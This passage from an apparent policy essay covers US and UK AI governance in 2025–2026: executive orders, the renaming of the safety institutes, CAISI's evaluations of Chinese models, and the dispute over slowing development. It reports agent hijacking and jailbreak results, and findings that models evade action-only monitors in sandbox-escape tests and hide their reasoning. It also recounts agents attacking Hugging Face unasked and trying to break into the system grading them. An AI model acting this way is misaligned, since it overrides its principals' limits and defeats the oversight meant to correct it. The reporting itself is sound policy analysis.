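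Later that month the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The race argument had limits even in a Republican-majority chamber, but much of the opposition was about children, artists, consumers and states' rights rather than evidence about frontier models. Later attempts also failed; DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) mentions criticism from both parties and resistance from some governors.

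### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January, under the heading "Winning the Race". It opens with a statement by Trump that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), compares the contest to the space race and gives a more specific reason for racing: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. Having the largest ecosystem is a different goal from being first to AGI, which the US-China commission had urged the country to pursue in 2024. Delaying one model by a few months would matter less in a race for the largest ecosystem than in a race to AGI.

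The Plan took some of the evidence of danger seriously. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* describes a proposed programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to work out why models behave as they do (interpretability), keep them doing what their operators want (control) and stop them from failing under attack or in unfamiliar conditions (robustness). The Plan also called for a national system of AI evaluations and a "hackathon" to search AI systems for weaknesses. It acknowledged that frontier models might help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and it assigned CAISI to test for such risks.

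Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the research because even a model's creators often cannot explain why it produced a particular output. The Institute for Law & AI expected each of the three interpretability proposals to be useful for frontier AI security and approved of the emphasis on standards set by CAISI. Neither group had a particular interest in praising the administration, so their approval is more informative than that of its allies. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* is also favourable, but for a different reason: it presents the plan's more than 90 policy goals as a way to win the race against China and other rivals.

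Race framing did not always lead officials to ignore danger in 2025. The White House justified the interpretability research partly by the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in high-stakes national security work. An unreliable model is a military handicap, so a government that wants to win has a reason to look for unreliability. But the Plan treated unpredictability as a problem for researchers to solve while development continued, and did not require any developer to wait for the results. It also depended on Congress to provide much of the money.

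### The December order against state laws

On 11 December, Trump returned to the subject of state AI laws with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). This time the competitive reason was explicit, though the order still did not name China. It described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and said that to win, American companies had to be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation".

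Trump made three complaints about state laws. He said that fifty sets of rules were hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. He also said that some states were forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and that some laws reached beyond the state's borders. None of these complaints depends on competition with China. Von der Leyen had used the first to defend the AI Act, though she wanted one set of safety rules and Trump wanted one "minimally burdensome" standard.

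A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so Trump relied on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary 90 days to list the most onerous ones. States on the list could lose some of their federal broadband funding. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but leave state child safety protections in place. He evidently accepted that some dangers justify state rules despite the race with China. He made no such exception for catastrophic risks and did not explain why, though he left room to add other topics.

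An earlier draft of the order, which leaked on 20 November, came closer to an explanation. It criticised California's new law on frontier models and dismissed the fear of catastrophe behind that law as purely speculative. This objection is about the evidence and does not depend on China, but the draft cited no findings to support it. The signed order omits the passage. Trump's staff may have changed their minds about the danger or thought the order would be easier to defend without the passage.

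The order could also affect how much evidence governments receive. Trump told the commerce secretary to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. If courts struck down state reporting rules before a national standard existed, officials would learn less about the dangers of new models, even if nobody intended that. A demanding national standard could instead give officials more information, since it would also cover developers in states without reporting rules.

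## The renaming of the American and British safety institutes

In 2025, the American and British governments removed "safety" from the names of the institutes that test frontier models for them. The change may or may not be significant, but the institutes publish mandates and test results, so anyone can compare their work before and after it.

### What the American institute was for

The Biden administration announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, above all by evaluating the most advanced models.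 It would also develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content and give researchers places to "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". The announcement listed no particular catastrophe and did not mention loss of control, though "emerging AI risks" could easily cover it.

The American institute had no regulatory power. It wrote guidance and had a research consortium with about 280 members after a year, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. It tested models only when their developers agreed, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. In December 2024, it and its British counterpart published the results of a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model.

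Competition was already part of the American institute's purpose. When the U.S. Department of Commerce published the institute's strategy in 2024, it said that safety fosters innovation and that the rules for AI should come from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust", which presumably excluded China.

### Lutnick's new mandate

Wired reported in March 2025, before the American institute was renamed, that a new agreement for the consortium's researchers no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills expected of them. It asked them to prioritise economic competitiveness and reducing ideological bias. The new wording showed 280 organisations their government partner's new priorities, though it does not prove that any researcher dropped a project.

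On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He gave no example, and the institute had never been able to impose a standard. He also promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, found the statement somewhat contradictory, because developers apparently had to meet national security standards but would not be limited by them.

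| | Safety institute, 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers to study | Emerging risks and known impacts, with no list | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Models to evaluate | The most advanced ones | American and adversaries' systems, with extra checks on the latter for backdoors and foreign influence |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned |
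| International competition | Not mentioned | Assess its state and the spread of foreign AI |
| Work abroad | Coordinate with allied institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and ensure US dominance of standards |
| Partners | Academia, industry, government and civil society | Developers and evaluators, plus defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |

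The clearest deletion is content authentication. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that in March 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, described watermarking, which helps people tell synthetic content from real, as a focus of its work. Safety also disappeared as a goal in its own right. Loss of control is harder to count as a deletion because the founding announcement did not name it either.

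Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". If it means that a danger has already done harm, the word would exclude loss of control, but it would also exclude an AI-assisted biological attack, and biosecurity is on his list. If it means that testers can demonstrate the relevant ability in a laboratory, much of the evidence on loss of control qualifies too, including cases of models breaking the rules of a test. The words "such as" also leave the list open. CAISI may therefore study loss of control, but nobody has told it to, and a small office will usually start with the tasks on its list.

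The mandate mentions hidden misbehaviour only as something to look for in adversaries' systems. Its example is a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave. Checking Chinese models for backdoors is sensible, but models can also pick up unintended tendencies in training, and this can happen as easily in American models as in Chinese ones. Lutnick did say, however, that CAISI would look for vulnerabilities and threats in both American and foreign systems.

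Several of the new tasks make sense only in a contest between nations. But Lutnick's stated complaint was about censorship and regulation, and he did not say that testing American models would help China win. His statement is therefore better evidence that officials wanted CAISI to help the United States compete with China than that they used the competition as an excuse to ignore a danger.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

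The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and the first came out that September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

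The differences in security were much larger. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

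Two later evaluations dealt mostly with the rivalry with China. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. It found that the model's censorship was heavy in Chinese and much lighter in English, but published no results on whether the model would help with an attack. In May, CAISI (2026) reported DeepSeek V4 Pro's abilities and running costs but no safeguard tests, and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier.

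CAISI derived that figure with a method from school testing called item response theory, which treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ on the same scale. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

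According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model performed as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more believable because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some non-public ones, whose answers a model could hardly have learned in training.

The fullest evaluation is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Overall it matched an American model from about six months earlier, and at hacking it matched one from about four months earlier. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did,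 though CAISI measured only how willing and detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct.

Some results were good for Z.ai. No publicly available hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2. An office that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would have had little reason to publish that finding, so publishing it makes the unfavourable results more credible.

Later in July, CAISI and the British institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

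Regardless of who wins the race, these models deserve close scrutiny because users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The same applies to American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Whether American models got the same treatment

Every assessment of a particular model that NIST lists after the renaming is of a Chinese model. American models went through many of the same tests, but as reference points.

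CAISI's reports on Chinese models nevertheless contain evidence that the models best able to attack software are American. ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark, tests how well models can build attacks using 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57%. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the most capable models achieved the most severe outcome, running code of their own choosing, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. CAISI presents these results as a Chinese lag.

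For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without the outer layer of safeguards that the public versions have. For the safeguard tests, it turned that layer back on but ran GLM-5.2 without one, as someone who downloaded the model would. This fairly compares what an attacker would face, but it is weaker evidence of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

CAISI does examine American models in private. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release, and that it had renegotiated earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. Pre-release review under the June 2026 order is separate, but it was no more open at first. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models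 remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

Confidentiality could explain some of the silence. Developers share unreleased models on condition that testers keep secrets, and a detailed account of a weakness can help attackers. But the British institute has published named results for several OpenAI models, including how the Astra models broke into its hardest network, so access does not always require secrecy. A simpler explanation is that the White House asked CAISI for public reports on Chinese models but not on American ones.

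The result is lopsided evidence about AI's dangers. An American official who reads only CAISI's published assessments will learn that Chinese models have weak safeguards and are months behind American ones. Both findings are useful, and both make the race look winnable. The official will not find a full account of what the newest American model can do, even if CAISI has written one for other officials.

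CAISI has done some work on models' tendencies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* features a research post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a subject not on Lutnick's list. NIST has also issued guidance on handling incidents during model training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model's help.

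### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference and said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which is consistent with excluding bias only if bias had been a small part of that work. He justified the new name on grounds of crime and national security rather than competition with China.

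The institute kept working on loss of control, although a reader in February 2025 could reasonably have expected it to drop the subject, which was not among his main examples. The UK government lists among the institute's programmes the Alignment Project, which funds research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The institute also kept studying influence on people, a subject not closely related to bombs or hacking. It features its large experiments on how AI models persuade, which appeared in *Science*.

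In May 2026 the institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a report on whether people will be able to oversee AI systems. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and non-profit groups about how auditing, monitoring and investigating AI systems are likely to change. They expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless somebody intervened.

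By December the institute had test results. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that "alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot guarantee how their systems will behave. Developers therefore often use one model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. This works only if the text reveals what the model is doing. The institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at following instructions to control what their reasoning shows. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them), recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

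A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which makes its good behaviour there harder to interpret. The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

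This evidence bears directly on whether people would notice in time if they were losing control of a model. It doesn't prove that they will lose control, and the escape attempts happened because testers asked for them. It is also unwelcome evidence about the most advanced American models, and it comes from a security body of a close American ally.

### Protection, narrowing or new priorities

Renaming a safety institute may protect its existing work from politicians who dislike the old name. The new name may instead come with narrower research, or the government may want the institute to do different work.

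| Reading | Budget and staff | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Protective label | Stay level or grow | Old subjects continue in new words |
| Narrowing | May stay level, but specialists in the excluded dangers leave | Results on those dangers dry up |
| New priorities | Move to the new tasks | New tasks dominate and old subjects become rarer |

The British record fits the first row fairly well. UK AISI calls itself the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security, and its output on oversight grew after the renaming. Showing that the new name protected this work would require evidence that ministers might otherwise have cut it, and Kyle's announcement contains none. The word "security" at least did not prevent the institute from studying loss of control. The exception is bias, where the announcement openly narrowed the institute's work.

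Early opinion on the American change was divided. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed CAISI's attention to security vulnerabilities in domestic and foreign models, and asked Congress to give it enough resources and authority. Carvao argued a month after the announcement that the renaming marked a turn from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Both views were predictions, because CAISI had not yet published its first evaluation of a Chinese model.

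Carvao's view has held up better. CAISI's published assessments follow the new mandate closely, while NIST's guidance and its post on cheating show that work on older subjects has continued on a smaller scale. The focus has also narrowed somewhat, though this is easier to see in what CAISI publishes than in what it studies. If its private tests cover loss of control, the government may have evidence that Congress and the public do not.

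The American centre's funding and staffing do not fit any of the three readings neatly. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. That is very little, but a small budget is not by itself evidence of a cut. The centre has also lost staff. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been doubling as acting director. A government that badly wanted an authoritative measure of Chinese AI would presumably have supported the office that produces it. Neglect explains the funding and staffing better than a plan to suppress evidence does.

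The same report says that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking in August why it no longer released its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. "Stopped" is a little too strong, since the guidance on incidents and the draft on uplift appeared under the centre's newest name, though neither replaces test results.

In the autumn of 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, explains that the federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate. NIST kept the centre's June 2025 mandate almost word for word, changing "AI" to "SI", whereas the 2025 renaming had also changed the centre's job.

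Who receives the findings may matter more than the name. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could then alter or mute unwelcome findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but notes that it cannot legally compel companies to hand over their models. Most of those companies are American, and they could stop cooperating whatever the institute is called.

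## The postponed order and the rejected slowdown of 2026

In 2025 American officials mostly talked about the race with China in general terms. In 2026 President Trump twice had to answer a specific proposal, and both times he cited the lead over China. The first, in May, was an order drafted by his own officials on testing frontier models. The second, in September, was a call from the heads of leading AI companies to slow down. Each proposal required a decision, so one can ask whether the argument about China changed that decision.

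### Mythos and the May draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company kept it from the public. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, explains that Anthropic shared it only with the US government and a small group of technology and financial companies, for fear that hackers would use it against critical infrastructure. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about the model. Banks feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money, and Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reports that threats to the payment system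 helped draw Bessent into AI policy.

Anthropic was soon no longer the only source of evidence. OpenAI's tests of its own GPT-5.5, and separate tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, showed that GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos. American officials evidently believed the evidence, because the White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Kahn notes that the White House did not examine OpenAI's release plans as closely. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon at the time, which may explain the unequal treatment better than any difference between the two models.

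Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give national security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners. The Commerce Department wanted its testing centre, CAISI, to stay in charge, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him for it on social media.

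Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, compared the May draft with the June text and found that both explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the draft, and developers of leading models were already submitting them to CAISI voluntarily. The draft would have placed about as light a burden on American companies as a testing policy can.

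### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May. He called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, while some of the executives he had invited were on their way to Washington. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He said that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

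According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, Trump had spoken between Wednesday night and Thursday morning with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, an investor who had been his chief AI adviser until March. Semafor's sources said the three, along with sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in Vice President Vance's office, had persuaded the White House to drop the plan. All these accounts come from unnamed people, and none reveals what Musk or Zuckerberg told the president. Meta and xAI did not immediately reply to Axios' request for comment.

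Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. Then, according to a Politico story that Kahn summarises, he told Trump that voluntary review would work as a licence in practice and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. Neither objection that Politico reported mentions China, although Sacks believes that the United States is in a potentially existential race with China and that regulation would make it fall behind.

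A source familiar with the discussions gave Axios a simpler explanation: Trump "just hates regulation" and Sacks "hated" the order. The same source called the order unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted", a dismissive term for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Lennett attributes the remark about doomers to Sacks, but Axios attributes it only to the unnamed source, so it is weak evidence of Sacks's views and even weaker evidence of Trump's. The label also fits badly, because the people who had been warning the banks about Mythos were the Treasury secretary and the head of the central bank, and they were worried about hackers.

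### The order of 2 June

Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order without a ceremony. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens as the May draft did, by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump then acknowledged that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations". He gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the government's computer defences and to set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, for finding and repairing software flaws.

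The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, uses classified tests to decide whether a new model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Lennett identifies only one change to the review terms, the shorter access period. The White House wrote on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and said such oversight would have a chilling effect on free speech and innovation.

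The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before their release. By signing it, Trump accepted that at least one danger was real enough to test for. But the order is also an example of narrowing, because only hacking ability counts towards the threshold. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or that tended to evade its developer's control, would not be covered if it were mediocre at hacking. CAISI can still test for other dangers when developers agree. Nothing in the order suggests that competition with China was the reason for the narrow scope. A simpler explanation is that Mythos had frightened officials about hacking in particular.

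Critics faulted the order from both sides. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought the terms were not really voluntary and could give officials more control over how companies develop AI. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but feared that the NSA's director could use it against companies out of favour with the government, such as Anthropic. Thierer's and Londoño's objections were about the power of the American state and would apply equally if China had no AI industry.

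### Which reason decided the matter in May

Trump's remarks to reporters took the form of an outweighing argument. He did not dispute that Mythos was dangerous and objected only to the harm the order would do. He gave no estimate of that harm, and it is hard to see how it could have been large. CAISI estimated that month that the American lead was about eight months. If every American developer had volunteered for the full 90 days and delayed each release accordingly, the lead in released models would have shrunk by three months at most. The delays would not have added up from one model to the next if developers kept working during the reviews. A developer worried about falling behind could also have declined to take part.

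Other objections to the 90-day review were better. An industry source told Axios that companies were unsure whether they could share a model with allied governments for safety tests during the American review. A long review could also keep a model from banks and software companies that needed it to find their own weaknesses before attackers did. Both are reasons to shorten the review on safety grounds alone.

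Comparing the two texts helps narrow down the reasons for the postponement. Trump's signing in June suggests that he did not oppose all regulation, although he may not have considered a voluntary scheme to be regulation. If he had mainly feared that a later president would make the reviews compulsory, the June text should have added some protection against that, but Lennett found that the ban on licensing was already in the May text. Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 fits a concern about the lead, but it also fits the commercial interest of any company that wants to sell its models sooner.

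Politics may explain why Trump returned to the order. In the week of the cancellation, more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before their release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The institute is a campaign group with a stake in the result, but Kahn reports that other polls also found that most Republicans fear AI's effects on jobs and children.

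The administration was also inconsistent about regulation. According to Semafor, the White House had given OpenAI permission to seek AI rules in the states, despite Trump's December order against state AI laws. It would not have done so if it had expected any new rule to make the United States lose the race with China.

Most plausibly, Trump disliked the order, Sacks and perhaps the two executives gave him reasons to postpone it, and China was the reason he found easiest to give in public. The race argument may have taken 60 days from the reviewers, which matters because thorough testing takes time, but it did not stop the government from setting up pre-release review.

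### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei's reasons for slowing down went well beyond the misuse of hacking tools. On 12 September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this process could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

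The second was an incident in July in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to attack those targets, which were unrelated to their task, and they also tried to break into the system that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

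The July attack is the stronger evidence because it happened outside a laboratory and evaluators at METR investigated it. It shows that agents can do serious things that nobody asked for. The claim that they could take over the internet also depends on a forecast about capabilities, and Amodei presents it as a worry rather than a finding. His claim about faster progress relies heavily on the companies' reports about their own work, which outsiders can only partly check.

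Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he set out three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, if anyone could verify compliance. He thought the United States could keep its lead under a coordinated slowdown.

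Amodei received surprising support from his rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Yet in 2025 he had told senators that requiring government approval for new models would be disastrous for the American lead. Musk also agreed with Amodei, although he had reportedly lobbied against a voluntary review in May. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed too, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

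### Trump's replies

In his first answer, to reporters in Ireland on 13 September, Trump accepted the need for some rules, but he also disparaged the people giving the warning, denied the danger and argued that the race mattered more. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, but "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". He did not say who the forces were. Superville and Tang point out that the people raising these concerns included pioneers of the industry. Trump also said that whoever won AI would win, and suggested that winning would itself help to deal with the risks.

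His posts the next day were less mixed. He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX", and compared it to climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He offered no evidence about AI systems, and he didn't raise the reasonable objections that the July attack did little damage or that Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months was a guess.

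The claim about China was itself doubtful. That same week, the Chinese foreign ministry pushed back against the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", as Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. Beijing may have privately welcomed the calls, but the safety warnings behind them could still be true.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". This is better read as a reason to listen to them than as the criticism of their business sense he intended, since people seldom invent dangers to ruin themselves. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that his company was seeking rules to protect it from newer competitors. Sacks and Trump cannot both be right about what the companies stood to gain, because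 if the rules would bankrupt Anthropic, it is not asking for them out of greed.

Even on 14 September, Trump implied that AI poses some danger. He wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In June the White House had blocked two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around the models' safeguards against hacking.

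### Johnson, Sacks, Bessent and Huang

Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, sounded much less certain than Trump that the danger was imaginary. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", but did not want to lose the American edge over China, because that would be a national security threat. This is an example of outweighing, since he acknowledged the danger and weighed it against the race with China. He also had an objection unrelated to China. According to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), Johnson said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not yet understand. He proposed a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the companies.

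Some Republicans evidently still took the safety evidence seriously after almost two years of talk about the race with China. *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026) quotes John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, as saying that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead". He was already working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a bill that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him that development must slow down.

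Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models were so frightening, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Johnson likewise said that the companies could slow down without Congress, and Bessent said that they could stop whenever they liked, according to KTRH's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026).

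Sacks's willingness to let the companies slow down is hard to reconcile with the race argument. If the leading American companies all slowed down voluntarily, China would gain as much as if a law had required it. Someone who thinks that a slower America hands the future to China should oppose both, so Sacks's reply suggests that his real objection is to compulsion. The reply also leaves out Amodei's reason for wanting coordination, which is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't.

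Bessent's own position changed with the occasion. A few days before Amodei's essay, he had said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, and that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). This is the extreme form of the argument that the danger of losing to China outweighs safety risks. If losing to China were an unlimited loss, no ordinary accident could justify a delay that helped China at all. But losing control of AI might also leave no day after tomorrow, so the decision would still depend on how much a delay changes the probability of each outcome.

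On 15 September Bessent told Congress that the United States needed more open-source models to compete with China, and that Chinese companies were training their own models on the outputs of closed American ones (Revell, 2026, in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). In the same testimony he cited Mythos as a step towards AGI. The open-source models he wanted could make it easier to carry out the misuse he had warned the banks about, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The next day he told Curi and Caputo that the United States was open to talks with China on "avoiding shared risks".

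By October Bessent was criticising the companies' alarmism but conceding that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026) reports that he also said AI companies must take responsibility for their risks and that the United States would propose a joint system with China for warning of AI incidents. Part of his complaint was that the companies had offered no solutions, but Amodei had proposed three steps. The proposed warning system implies that Bessent thought AI incidents were a real possibility.

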